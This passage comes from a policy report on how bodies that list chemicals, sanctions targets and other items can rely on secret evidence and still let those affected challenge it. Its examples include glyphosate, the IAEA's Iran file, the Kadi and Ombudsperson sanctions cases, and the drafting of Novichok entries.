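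An organisation that judges every document correctly can still end up with a distorted picture, because governments choose what to send. The United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other country does. As a result, according to *Briefly Noted*, the agency has looked harder at Iran than at Pakistan, an American ally. Carnegie and Carson treat this as a subtle form of power. They argue that an organisation can keep its reputation by assessing fairly whatever it receives. Even if that is true, fair assessment doesn't supply the missing evidence about Pakistan. A listing body would have the same problem if governments sent it secret files only on chemicals their rivals made.

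### Three verdicts on one weedkiller

The dispute over glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, shows how much trust a body can lose by relying on secret evidence. In March 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". IARC uses only publicly available evidence. That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which also had unpublished studies from manufacturers, judged that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. A joint meeting of experts on pesticide residues, run by the WHO and the UN's food agency, reached a similar conclusion in 2016.

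The three bodies asked different questions, so the secret studies may not be the only reason they disagreed. The Dutch law firm Prakken d'Oliveira linked the disagreement to those studies, contrasting IARC's public evidence with EFSA's withheld studies.

| Body | Main question | What it assessed | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARC | Can it cause cancer at some level of exposure? | Glyphosate and products containing it | Publicly available | Probably carcinogenic |
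| EFSA | Is the active ingredient likely to cause cancer? | Mainly glyphosate alone | Public and unpublished | Unlikely to be a carcinogenic hazard |
| Joint residue meeting | Do residues in food pose a risk? | Exposure through diet | Public and unpublished | Unlikely to pose a risk through diet |

The residue meeting's conclusion doesn't directly contradict IARC's, because a chemical can cause cancer at high doses and still be harmless in the amounts people eat. The meeting said it couldn't rule out that glyphosate causes cancer in mice at very high doses.

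EFSA's conclusion is harder to reconcile with IARC's, but they differ partly because the two bodies assessed different things. Farmers spray glyphosate mixed with other chemicals that help it stick to leaves or enter the plant. IARC counted studies of these mixtures, while EFSA concentrated on glyphosate itself and suggested that the other ingredients might explain some of the DNA damage IARC had reported.

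The two bodies also interpreted some of the same evidence differently. Both considered published studies of farm workers, in which IARC found limited evidence of a link to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, and EFSA found very limited evidence. They also disagreed about tumours in mice, partly over which statistical test to use, and publishing every study wouldn't have settled that question. IARC gave weight to tests of whether tumours became more common as the dose rose. The European assessment had relied more on comparing each group of dosed animals with the undosed group, a method that can miss a gradual increase.

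Unpublished evidence still made some difference, though how much is uncertain. EFSA said it had considered studies that IARC hadn't. In a 2019 article, Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has testified for cancer patients suing the manufacturer, compared IARC's review with one by the US Environmental Protection Agency. He reported that 99% of the industry's unpublished tests for genetic damage had been negative, whereas about 70% of the peer-reviewed tests had found damage. But the published tests more often used the sprayed mixtures, and journals may prefer positive results. The difference could reflect either of these or bias by the companies, and the comparison doesn't show which.

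IARC's rule against unpublished evidence had a drawback too. Aaron Blair, who chaired its glyphosate panel, also worked on a large American study of farmers and pesticide users. Reuters reported in 2017 that he knew of unpublished results from that study showing no link with lymphoma. He testified in a lawsuit that those data would have made it less likely that glyphosate met IARC's criteria. IARC couldn't use the data, which came from government scientists. Its rule can therefore exclude independent research as well as a company's claims about its own product.

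### What the EU court decided

Outsiders could not judge the quality of EFSA's secret studies without reading them. Agence Europe's *EFSA should have published toxicity and carcinogenicity studies of glyphosate* reports that Anthony Tweedale asked for two toxicity studies of glyphosate in 2014. Four members of the European Parliament later asked for cancer studies. EFSA released some data from the studies but withheld other parts, including the methods and the discussion of results, so readers could not judge the experiments that produced the data.

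EFSA argued that publication would harm the companies' commercial interests. Two pesticide companies, Monsanto and Cheminova, joined the court cases to support EFSA. But as De Bandt's *EFSA's decisions refusing access to the toxicity and carcinogenicity studies* explains, EU law presumes that the public interest in information that "relates to emissions into the environment" outweighs a firm's commercial interests. The only exception is information about investigations.

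The dispute was therefore about whether a laboratory study of rats relates to emissions. In two rulings on 7 March 2019, T-716/14 and T-329/17, the EU's General Court decided that it does. Farmers release glyphosate into the environment whenever they use it as intended, so its emissions are not hypothetical. The court's press release, which the European Ombudsman (2019) carried in its daily news, adds that the public has an interest in knowing what is released and in understanding how emissions could affect the environment. The court annulled both refusals, and EFSA later released the studies.

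The rulings were about access to documents, and the court didn't decide whether glyphosate causes cancer. EFSA told FeedNavigator that the case gave useful guidance to bodies that interpret the EU's access rules. The same reasoning would help little with a product that stays inside a factory or a computer, because the court relied on glyphosate being sprayed outdoors.

Three months later, the EU adopted Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021 and goes further than the rulings. EFSA now publishes the studies that support an application without waiting for a request. A company can still ask it to withhold certain details, such as a manufacturing process, but must show that publication could cause significant harm. EFSA also asks the public whether other relevant studies exist, and in exceptional cases the European Commission can order a new study to check a disputed result.

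The regulation also deals with selective disclosure. Companies and laboratories must notify EFSA of a study when they commission it, before they know the result. If a company later omits the study from its application without a good reason, EFSA can refuse to process the application. Companies have left studies out before. In 2023, the Swedish researchers Axel Mie and Christina Rudén identified 35 studies of pesticides' effects on brain development that companies had sent to American regulators, nine of which the companies had not given to the EU authorities. Opening EFSA's files would not have revealed these omissions, because the studies weren't in them.

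### What outside scientists found

Once EFSA released the glyphosate studies, outside scientists found serious weaknesses in some of them. The campaign group SumOfUs commissioned Armen Nersesyan and Siegfried Knasmüller, cancer researchers in Vienna, to assess 53 company tests for genetic damage. In 2021 they judged two reliable, 17 partly reliable and 34 unreliable, mostly because the tests, some of them decades old, fell short of current international guidelines. These flaws don't show that glyphosate damages DNA, but they weaken the tests as evidence that it doesn't. Critics couldn't point out the flaws while EFSA was relying on the studies, because the studies were secret.

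The cancer studies in animals produced less agreement. Christopher Portier, an American statistician who has testified for people suing the manufacturer, reanalysed 13 of them in 2020, using data from regulatory documents and reviews. He found 37 statistically significant increases in tumours and concluded that glyphosate can cause cancer in laboratory animals. Kenny Crump and colleagues analysed ten studies that year. Each study covers many types of tumour, so some will seem to increase by chance. After correcting for this, Crump's team found no strong evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in animals.

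Scientists still disagreed about cancer after gaining access to the data, but they could now argue about a particular statistical correction, which is more useful than arguing about whether a company had hidden something. European regulators kept to their conclusion. In 2023, EFSA completed another review without identifying any critical area of concern, and the European Commission renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years. Access to the data let critics explain much more precisely why they thought that decision was wrong.

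### A retraction after 25 years

Unpublished evidence can also reach the public through an article that appears to have checked it. In 2000, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review in Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology that found that Roundup posed no health risk to people. It became one of the most cited papers on glyphosate. The journal retracted it in late 2025, after the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes asked it to.

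Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's editors, gave several reasons. The review's conclusion about cancer rested only on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other long-term studies already existed. Internal emails released in American lawsuits suggested that Monsanto employees had helped write the paper without being named as authors. The three men might also have received undisclosed payments from the company. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, said the paper's acknowledgements mentioned Monsanto's involvement.

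The retraction doesn't show that Monsanto's studies were wrong. Regulators had their own copies and could assess them directly, so the retraction doesn't overturn their decisions either. But most readers in 2000 couldn't see the studies, and they reasonably took the review as an independent judgement of them. If Monsanto helped write the review, those readers were relying on the company's account of its own evidence. Readers of a summary of secret evidence need to know who wrote it and have reason to trust them.

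### Iran and the documents it could not keep

No one in the glyphosate dispute accused a government of breaking a treaty. Iran was in a harder position when the IAEA asked it to respond to intelligence documents it had not been given. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) describes such intelligence sharing as risky but critical to verification, and Iran's case illustrates both points.

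In 2005, the United States showed IAEA officials documents that had reportedly come from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. The documents described work to process uranium, test explosives and redesign a missile's nose cone, and seemed to connect this work to a nuclear weapon. The agency called the material the "alleged studies". In August 2007, the agency agreed to give Iran access to the documents it had, and Iran agreed to review them and reply.

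The agency could not fully keep its side of the agreement. It reported in May 2008 that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and wasn't authorised to give Iran copies. It had also seen some documents that it did not possess, so it couldn't make them available. IAEA officials had shown Iranian officials part of the file at meetings, but a page shown at a meeting is much less useful than a copy that specialists can examine for signs of forgery.

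Iran said in a 117-page response that the documents were fakes. It complained that it was being asked to prove its innocence against evidence whose originals nobody had produced. But the IAEA reported that Iran didn't dispute some of the facts in the documents and said the activities were civilian or involved conventional weapons.

In an earlier case, in 2003, the IAEA examined documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. It compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government and told the UN Security Council that the documents weren't authentic. It could do this because it had the documents themselves and something reliable to compare them with. With the alleged studies, Iran was the party best placed to make a similar comparison, so the limits on copying made the evidence harder to test as well as harder to accept. In 2009, the IAEA reported that restrictions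 imposed by some member states were making detailed discussions with Iran more difficult.

Leaking a document doesn't solve this problem. In 2012, the Associated Press published a page of calculations said to come from Iran's weapons work. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012) published an assessment arguing that the page could not strengthen the case against Iran, because outsiders knew too little about it. Readers could see the page but didn't know enough about its origin to judge it.

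The IAEA later explained its reasoning more fully. In November 2011, it published a detailed annex describing its evidence, which by then included information from more than ten member states, and called the information "overall, credible". In December 2015, it concluded that Iran had done coordinated work relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some technical skills. The agency's governing board then closed the matter.

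Israel added to the evidence in 2018, when it revealed thousands of documents, photos and videos that its agents had stolen from a warehouse in Tehran. Riemer and Sobelman (2019), in *Coercive Disclosure*, describe this as part of an Israeli policy of publishing intelligence to pressure opponents. Iran called the archive a fabrication, but what Israel released broadly fits the IAEA's finding of an organised programme before 2003. The agency's main conclusion therefore seems to have been accurate, even though Iran could not properly examine the file behind it.

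That doesn't make the procedure fair, because nobody could have been sure in 2008 that the documents would prove reliable. The IAEA could have told its members that it would publicly rely on a document only if it could give the accused government a copy, with the source's identity removed where possible. It would probably have received fewer documents. Courts that review sanctions have had to decide whether to impose a similar condition, and they can cancel a listing when a government refuses to meet it. The IAEA had no such power, so it had to keep asking the governments that supplied the file for permission to share it.

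## How can those affected challenge a listing based on evidence they cannot see?

The UN Security Council keeps a list of people and organisations that it associates with Al-Qaida and Islamic State (ISIL). The list works much like a schedule of chemicals, except that most entries are people, and governments often propose them based on intelligence. Someone on the list can lose access to their bank account without learning who informed on them. Challenges by listed people have produced more law on secret evidence than any chemicals treaty has.

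### How a name gets on the list

Any UN member can propose a name to a committee of the Security Council's 15 members. The proposing government supplies a statement of its case and may mark parts as confidential to the committee. The committee decides by consensus. It doesn't need a criminal conviction, because the Council regards the sanctions as preventive.

The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026) announced that one man was added to the sanctions list on 26 March 2026. Governments then had to freeze his assets, stop him crossing their borders and keep arms from reaching him.

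Since 2008, the committee has also had to publish a narrative summary of its reasons for each listing, describing the acts that connect the person to the group and giving whatever dates and names it is willing to release. A reader may learn that a man raised money for Al-Qaida in a certain year, but not whether the committee relied on a bank record, an intercepted call or a prisoner's statement. The government that proposed the listing can ask to stay anonymous.

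### The Kadi case

In October 2001, the committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, without telling him why. The EU copied the UN list into a regulation that froze his assets in every member state. Kadi couldn't sue the Security Council, so he challenged the regulation.

The EU's General Court ruled against Kadi in 2005. It reasoned that reviewing the regulation would mean reviewing the Security Council's decision, which it could do only for breaches of the most basic norms of international law. In September 2008, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that ruling. It held that it was reviewing an EU law, and that every EU law must respect fundamental rights, even one that carries out a UN decision. The EU had told Kadi neither the grounds nor the evidence for his listing, so he couldn't defend himself and the judges had nothing to review. The court annulled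 the regulation as it applied to him, but left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

The European Commission obtained the narrative summary from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his comments and listed him again that November. The General Court annulled this second listing in 2010. The Commission, the Council of the EU (which represents the member governments) and Britain appealed.

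They lost in July 2013, in the judgment that set the current test. EU judges must check that a listing has a sufficiently solid factual basis. At least one of the authority's stated reasons must be specific, supported by evidence, and sufficient by itself to justify the listing. The authority bears the burden of proof, so a listed person doesn't have to prove a negative, which Iran complained it was being asked to do.

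If the authority can't show its evidence to the listed person for security reasons, it can show it to the judges, who decide whether the secrecy is justified. If they decide the secrecy isn't justified and the authority still refuses to disclose the evidence, they ignore that evidence. If they decide the secrecy is justified, they can have the authority give the person a summary, and they must consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because the person couldn't answer it in full.

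The court found most of the reasons for listing Kadi specific enough. One was that an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia might have been planned at a Bosnian bank in which he held shares. Kadi was able to answer this allegation with a denial, and the Commission had no evidence to rebut him. The court rejected another reason as too vague because it accused him of owning Albanian firms that passed money to extremists, but didn't name the firms or the extremists or say when this happened. Kadi's victory made little practical difference, because the UN committee had already delisted him in October 2012.

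Kadi's case showed that the institution defending an EU sanctions listing may never have seen the evidence for it, and this problem recurs. The EU accused Fulmen, an Iranian electrical company, of installing equipment at a secret nuclear site. When Fulmen sued, the Council of the EU told the judges that the proof came from confidential sources but produced none of it. In November 2013 the Court of Justice confirmed that the listing was void. The accusation may have been true, but a government that wants a listing to survive in the EU has to trust the judges with its evidence. In 2015 the General Court adopted special rules for handling confidential evidence of this kind.

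### The UN Ombudsperson

The Security Council created the post of Ombudsperson in December 2009, after the 2008 Kadi judgment raised the possibility that European courts would stop governments from applying UN sanctions. The Ombudsperson reviews requests for removal from the ISIL and Al-Qaida list. People on the UN's other sanctions lists can't use the procedure.

After receiving a petition, the Ombudsperson spends about four months asking governments for information and at least two more in dialogue with the petitioner, usually including an interview. The Ombudsperson then sends the committee a comprehensive report with a recommendation, which depends on whether there is enough information today to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. Someone who has left a terrorist group can therefore come off the list even if the original decision was right.

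If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name on the list, it stays. A recommendation to delist takes effect 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep the name or one of them refers the question to the Security Council. Before this rule was introduced in 2011, a single government could block a removal. No recommendation to delist was overturned in the next decade.

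Richard Malanjum, a Malaysian judge, was the Ombudsperson in 2024. His *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (Malanjum, 2024) reports that the office had accepted 111 petitions by 26 September that year, of which 102 had completed the full procedure and been decided. Successful petitions had removed 66 people and 28 organisations from the list. Comparing these figures with earlier ones from the United Nations (2018) shows how the success rate has changed.

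| | Up to August 2018 | August 2018 to September 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases decided | 74 | 28 | 102 |
| Delisting granted | 57 | 14 | 71 |
| Delisting refused | 17 | 14 | 31 |
| Share granted | 77% | 50% | 70% |

The fall could mean that the weakest listings were removed first, or that governments now supply better evidence. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the UN never names petitioners who fail and the reports on their cases are confidential.

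The Ombudsperson can read classified evidence only if the government that holds it agrees. By September 2024 the office had 22 standing agreements or arrangements for this and one ad hoc arrangement, while the UN had 193 member countries. Malanjum wanted more governments to sign before a case came up, because the procedure's deadlines leave little time to negotiate. In the two cases that closed during the six months his report covered, seven governments didn't answer his requests. Some of the governments that had proposed a listing sent detailed information, but others gave only their position on whether the person should stay listed.

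Petitioners who fail may learn little that would help them try again. Malanjum had recommended in three successive reports that the committee consider updating its narrative summaries to reflect his findings. Without such updates, a person who petitions a second time may be answering allegations that the first investigation had already narrowed or dropped. The Security Council adopted several of his other proposals when it renewed the mandate in June 2024, and its resolution now provides for a redacted version of the comprehensive report.

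Few people use the procedure. The office received no new petitions in those six months, and Malanjum thought this was partly because listed people didn't know it existed.

The office's independence is also in doubt. Earlier Ombudspersons complained that the UN hired them as consultants, which gave them less security than judges or permanent staff. When one left in 2017, the Security Council's members took months to agree on a successor, which left nobody to make recommendations on cases that were ready for one. The United Nations (2018) reported that the post was still empty on 7 February 2018 and that the staff were working "informally" from instructions the last Ombudsperson had left. The United Nations' *Historical Guide of the Ombudsperson Process* lists an "update" for that month instead of the usual report.

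### Special advocates and the duty to disclose the core of a case

An ombudsperson investigates for both sides, while a special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who reads the secret file and argues for the person it concerns. Britain introduced special advocates in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights criticised how the country reviewed deportations on national security grounds.

A special advocate can talk freely with the person and their ordinary lawyers until the government hands over the secret file. After that, the advocate needs the court's permission to communicate with them about the case, and the government can object. The person can still send the advocate written messages, but doesn't know what would be useful. If the file places a man at a meeting in Karachi on a certain day, he may have a hospital record showing he was in Leeds, but the advocate can't ask him for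 it. Special advocates can attack a file's logic, find contradictions in it and argue that parts of it don't need to be secret, but they find it much harder to produce contrary evidence. In 2011, most of Britain's special advocates told the government that the procedure was inherently unfair.

In *A and Others v. United Kingdom*, decided in February 2009, the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of suspected terrorists whom Britain had detained without trial. Special advocates had represented them in closed hearings. The court held that a special advocate can make up for secrecy only if the detainee knows enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions.

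The court then examined each detainee's case. Some detainees knew that the government accused them of buying particular equipment or possessing particular documents, so they could reply. Two others knew that the government accused them of raising money for groups linked to Al-Qaida. They had seen evidence that large sums had moved, but the evidence connecting the money to terrorism was secret. The court found that Britain had violated the rights of those two, and of two more who had received only general accusations of belonging to extremist groups.

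Later that year Britain's highest court applied the rule to control orders, which restricted suspects' movements. Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges, thought the European court was wrong but accepted that he had to follow it. In 2010, the Court of Appeal extended the rule to Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had cut off from British financial markets. The rule can therefore protect a company facing economic restrictions as well as a detained person.

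EU law has a similar rule. In *ZZ* (2013), the Court of Justice considered the case of a man with French and Algerian nationality whom Britain had refused to readmit on security grounds. It ruled that a government may withhold evidence to protect its security, but must always tell the person the essence of the grounds for its decision.

The duty to disclose doesn't apply to every dispute. In 2011, the UK Supreme Court refused to apply it in the case of an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination. The court considered that less was at stake for him than for someone under detention or a control order. A manufacturer whose chemical is added to a treaty list might or might not be owed disclosure, depending on how badly the listing would damage the company.

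### Summaries in trade law

In a dispute over unfairly cheap imports, companies have to show government investigators their prices, costs and customers, and their competitors need to be able to challenge that information. World Trade Organization rules therefore require a company that submits confidential information to also supply a non-confidential summary.

eCFR's *Establishing business proprietary treatment of information* sets out the US Commerce Department's rules for companies that submit secret information. A company must put each secret item in brackets and explain why it deserves protection. It must also file a public version that summarises each item "in sufficient detail to permit a reasonable understanding of the substance". If it claims that an item can't be summarised, it must fully explain why. It can generally summarise numbers by giving indices, grouped figures, or figures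 within 10 percent of the true ones. The department rejects a filing that breaks the rules and won't consider it unless the company corrects it within two business days.

To see how this works, take a chemical maker whose output fell from 52,000 tonnes to 46,800 and then to 39,000 over three years. It could publish any of these series:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
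| True figures (secret) | 52,000 | 46,800 | 39,000 | 25% |
| Index | 100 | 90 | 75 | 25% |
| Rounded figures | 50,000 | 45,000 | 40,000 | 20% |
| Figures chosen to exaggerate the fall | 57,200 | 46,800 | 35,100 | 39% |
| Figures chosen to hide the fall | 46,800 | 46,800 | 42,900 | 8% |

The index shows the exact trend but not the size of the business. The other public series show its size, but they give very different impressions of the trend, even though every figure in them is within 10 percent of the truth. A listing body that adopted this rule should ask for both an index and a range, or require the company to adjust every year's figure by the same percentage.

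American trade law also lets a company's own lawyers read its opponents' secrets under an administrative protective order. *An Introduction to Administrative Protective Order Practice* (Bardos, 1996) sets out the rules at the International Trade Commission, which decides whether imports have harmed US producers. The lawyers promise to use the information only in that case and not to share it with anyone who hasn't been approved, including colleagues in their own firm. The Commission excludes anyone who advises the client on pricing or similar competitive decisions. Unlike a special advocate, the lawyer is chosen by the client and can keep talking to the client throughout, as long as the lawyer doesn't reveal the secrets.

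For classified information the system offers much less. Commerce doesn't have to disclose it to the lawyers at all.

### When an agency redacts too much

The International Trade Commission redacted far more than it needed to. It collects much of its evidence through questionnaires, and it treated every answer as confidential, whether or not the company had asked it to. A judge at the US Court of International Trade noted in *OCP S.A. v. United States* (Vaden, 2025) that if a company copied a sentence from the front page of a newspaper into its answer, a lawyer could be punished for quoting that sentence in public.

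Judge Vaden had first confronted the practice in a case about imported mattresses. In January 2024, he refused to withdraw an opinion that the Commission said contained secrets, because much of the information was already public, some of it from the Commission's own hearing. Later that month, the Commission filed a heavily redacted decision in a case about phosphate fertiliser from Morocco and Russia. Vaden ordered a hearing on the redactions and invited the parties to call witnesses who could explain what harm disclosure would do, but none of them called any.

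In March 2025 Vaden ruled that only one of the disputed items deserved protection, a detail of how the American producer Mosaic arranged warehouse space with its customers. The Commission had also redacted broad remarks about market conditions and facts that companies had published on their own websites. Vaden had questioned eight items about Mosaic, and the company wanted to protect only three of them, one only in part.

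The Commission then asked Vaden to make five redactions in his next decision. In July 2025 he refused all five requests, but left the redactions in place while an appeal was pending. Two of the requests had no support from any company. He held that anyone who wants a redaction must identify "specific, concrete harm" that disclosure would cause.

The appeals court agreed with him on the main points. In *In re United States* (Dyk, 2026), decided on 2 February 2026, it held that automatic secrecy was incompatible with the statute and that the trade court could release information the Commission had labelled confidential. But it required the trade court to let the Commission and the companies object before any release. In a companion ruling the same day, also by Dyk, the appeals court dismissed the Commission's appeal in the mattress case as moot because the disputed information had been public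 for more than two years.

Former Commission chair Okun and fellow trade lawyers Chase and Hwang had warned in *Legal Underpinnings of Preservation of the Confidentiality* (2025) that businesses with no stake in a case, such as buyers of the product, would share less information if they couldn't rely on the Commission's protection. The appeals court replied that the fear was "not supported by any evidence" and pointed out that the Commission can compel companies to answer.

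The trade lawyers' worry is more serious for a treaty's review committee, which usually can't compel anyone to provide information. That worry justifies protecting what a company asks to keep confidential, but not a quotation from a newspaper. Mosaic's response suggests that asking the owner of the confidential information about each item would remove many redactions without harming anyone.

### The tools against the five tests

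No tool passes all five tests of contestability by itself, partly because some tools are complete procedures and others only improve an existing procedure.

| Tool | Reason | Answer | Hearing | Review | Reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU court review after Kadi | Specific reasons required | Partial if only the judges see the evidence | After a first freeze, but before a renewal | Strong; judges can annul | Possible when the EU renews the listing |
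| UN Ombudsperson | Narrative summary, sometimes outdated | As far as governments permit | Only after listing | Independent investigator, but the committee or Council can overrule | Strong; uses present-day facts |
| Special advocate | No right to reasons | Indirect, with little input from the client | Depends on the procedure | Makes a judge's review more searching | Little help |
| Duty to disclose the core of the case | Strong | Enough to instruct a lawyer | Depends on the procedure | Requires a court to enforce it | Shows what new evidence would matter |
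| Trade summary with protective order | Strong | Strong, through the party's own lawyers | Before the decision | Courts can send the decision back | Periodic reviews of duties |

Trade law gives affected parties the best chance to challenge evidence they cannot see, largely because the confidential information belongs to companies that want a favorable ruling. A foreign producer that withholds its figures risks a higher duty, while a government that withholds intelligence from the UN Ombudsperson risks only the removal of a name from the sanctions list.

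Summaries of the evidence and independent review work better together. After *A v. United Kingdom*, a special advocate could test the secret details while the client answered the core allegations. A treaty body could do the same without a court by giving affected companies a summary and letting an independent reviewer read the undisclosed evidence.

### When the gist is the hazard

All five tools depend on the assumption that the gist of a secret can be disclosed safely. Suppose a treaty body lists an industrial solvent because a government laboratory has found an easy way to turn it into a nerve agent, and the manufacturer asks why it was listed. Any competent chemist who read a truthful one-sentence answer would learn that an easy method exists and where to start looking for it.

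The duty to disclose the essence of the case fails most clearly here. Under *ZZ*, a government that won't reveal the essence of its grounds can't defend its decision. If it drops its decision in a case like that, one man returns to Britain. With the solvent, it must either leave a route to a nerve agent uncontrolled or put strangers at risk by disclosing the essence.

The Kadi test is more flexible because it lets judges read evidence that the listed party can't. Judges could examine the laboratory's report and uphold the listing on a general reason, such as "risk of misuse". But the court rejected a similarly vague reason about the Albanian firms. The judges would also have to assess the chemistry without hearing from the people who know the solvent best.

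A special advocate could help if they were a cleared chemist or could consult one. Even then, the most useful question might reveal the secret. For example, if the route works only when the solvent lacks a certain stabiliser, the advocate needs to know whether the manufacturer adds it, but asking would point to the stabiliser.

The UN procedure would spread hazardous information further, because the Ombudsperson's report goes to all 15 committee members and sometimes to other governments. In one 2024 case, the office also sent the report to the petitioner's home country and to another government that had supplied information.

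Rounding also works poorly for hazardous information. A production figure rounded to within 10 percent is much less useful to a competitor, but a temperature within 10 percent of the right one may be all a poisoner needs. The trade rules do let a company say that no safe summary is possible, but they require it to explain why. A listing body could adopt that rule and have an independent scientist check the explanation.

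The manufacturer can still argue about who uses the solvent, what a substitute would cost and whether a lighter control would work. The body can usually tell it how many laboratories tried to repeat the finding and whether any failed, without describing the method. But the manufacturer has to rely on someone else's reading of the file to judge whether the route exists.

The body could require independent scientists to re-examine the secret finding on a set date, so that reopening the listing doesn't depend on the manufacturer identifying an error in a report it has never read.

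## How can a control list identify a hazard without explaining how to produce it?

In the solvent example, the manufacturer knew which chemical was on the list. Sometimes, however, naming the chemical is itself dangerous. A company needs to know what a ban covers to obey it, and a customs officer needs a description precise enough to match against a shipment. But the same description shows a would-be poisoner which of many possible chemicals governments worry about.

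Governments at first avoided this problem with the Novichok agents by not listing them. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but didn't try to add them to the Chemical Weapons Convention because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of nerve agent.

A drafter who decides to list such an item can word the entry in several ways. These wordings differ in how much notice the public gets, how easily officials can enforce the entry, how much of the hazard the wording conveys, and how easily those affected can challenge the entry.

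### Families of chemicals

A class entry defines a family of items by their shared features instead of naming each one. Suppose every chemical in a family has the same core and three places where a chemist can attach something. If the entry allows ten attachments at each place, it covers 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 chemicals in a few lines. If only five of them would make effective weapons, a reader can't tell from the entry which five.

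Governments added four entries to Schedule 1 in 2019. Two each cover a large family of Novichok agents, and a third names a single one. The fourth covers two families of an unrelated kind of nerve agent, which American scientists had studied but never developed into a weapon. The family entries describe what the members have in common and don't rank them by toxicity or by how easy they are to make.

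Examples help an inspector understand a family, but they can undo some of this protection because a reader may assume that the drafters picked the most dangerous members. A drafter could choose examples by a rule unrelated to danger, such as alphabetical order, and state the rule in the entry. The entry would still reveal that the family matters, which is how outside chemists narrowed down what had been used in Salisbury.

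Listing a larger family of chemicals makes its dangerous members harder to pick out, but it also makes the listing harder to enforce. OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Fifth Session* (2022) records a discussion of whether the new families were too large. Someone pointed out that very broad families would dramatically increase the number of chemicals the OPCW's partner laboratories had to handle. An OPCW chemist added that the laboratories had less reference data for the newly listed chemicals than for older ones.

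Customs officers have a more basic difficulty because most of them aren't chemists. They usually check a shipment by its name or by the registry number that identifies a known chemical. Costanzi told the board that one chemical can have many names and that non-chemists find chemical families hard to interpret. Family members that nobody has made yet have no registry number. Costanzi's research group was developing software to tell an officer whether a chemical falls within a listed family. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* notes that no single tool could do this at the time.

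An entry for a single chemical is much easier to check, but a weapons maker can evade it by switching to a closely related one. Costanzi and Koblentz therefore recommended extending the single-agent entry to cover the agent's whole chemical family.

Companies can challenge a class entry fairly easily if they see the wording before governments adopt it. The OPCW didn't publish the details of Russia's 2018 proposal. They became public in August 2019, when the US Commerce Department asked companies how the proposed entries would affect their business. Companies could hardly have answered without knowing which chemicals the entries covered.

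### Bans based on purpose

The basic ban in the Chemical Weapons Convention applies to toxic chemicals whether or not its schedules list them. Article II defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals and their precursors "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". This definition, known as the general-purpose criterion, covers unlisted agents, as it did the Novichoks before 2019, without naming them or explaining how to produce them.

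The definition is hard to enforce because officials can't see an owner's purpose. Chlorine disinfects drinking water and was also the probable weapon in Douma, so an officer who finds a tank of it doesn't know what the owner intends. Governments need evidence of intent before they can accuse the owner, who can then respond by showing a peaceful use. The convention therefore uses the definition to decide what is forbidden and the schedules to decide what governments must routinely declare.

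Drug control relies more heavily on lists of named chemicals, and traffickers have exploited that. In its report for 2018, the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors how governments apply the UN drug treaties, warned of "designer" precursors, ingredients created to get round the controls. A proposed EU regulation would combine a list with a test of purpose. According to Scitegrity, which sells compliance software, it would ban trade in listed chemicals with no known legitimate use except research. A laboratory could still buy small amounts after notifying the authorities, and would need a licence for more.

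### Effects and measured performance

An entry can also define an item by what it does. American officials screen patent applications for inventions that might threaten national security. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 1971 list used for this screening included solar generators more than 20% efficient. A reader could learn from this that the government cared about efficient solar cells, but could not learn how to make one. The entry also applied to every design, including those nobody had thought of in 1971.

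Thresholds like this go out of date. Many ordinary rooftop panels are now more than 20% efficient, so an entry from 1971 would cover products that anyone can buy. A threshold can also reveal a secret result. If nobody has publicly reported more than 15% and a government sets the threshold at 24%, a rival may conclude that a secret laboratory has reached 24%. This would be an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense. A round number well below the secret result would reveal less, but it would also cover more harmless products.

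A performance entry also has to specify a test, because the same solar cell performs differently in different light. Testing is a serious problem for poisons, because if a treaty banned every chemical above a certain toxicity, a company might have to make a poison to find out whether making it was legal. Performance entries work better for machines and software, which people can usually test without causing harm.

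### A public entry with a restricted annex

Another option is to publish a general entry and put the technical details in an annex that only officials and approved specialists can read. EU law limits how much a drafter can move into the annex.

In 2005, Gottfried Heinrich had to leave a plane because he had tennis rackets in his cabin luggage. Courthouse News reports that airline officials put the rackets in the same category as clubs and other bludgeons. The EU had never published the annex that listed the prohibited articles. Eleanor Sharpston, the advocate general who advised the Court of Justice on the case, thought this failure so serious that the regulation should be treated as non-existent, according to the European Court of Justice's *Advocate General Sharpston suggests that the implementing regulation on aviation security* (2008). The European Court of Justice's *A list of articles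 prohibited on board aeroplanes cannot be enforced* (2009) explains that the court ruled more narrowly, finding that an unpublished regulation has no binding force where it tries to impose obligations on individuals.

The court also found that the list wasn't the kind of information the EU treats as secret. There would be a stronger case for keeping a list of nerve agents secret than a list of sports equipment. But the ruling on unpublished obligations doesn't depend on whether the secrecy was justified, so a drafter should assume that the public entry must contain every duty imposed on individuals and companies.

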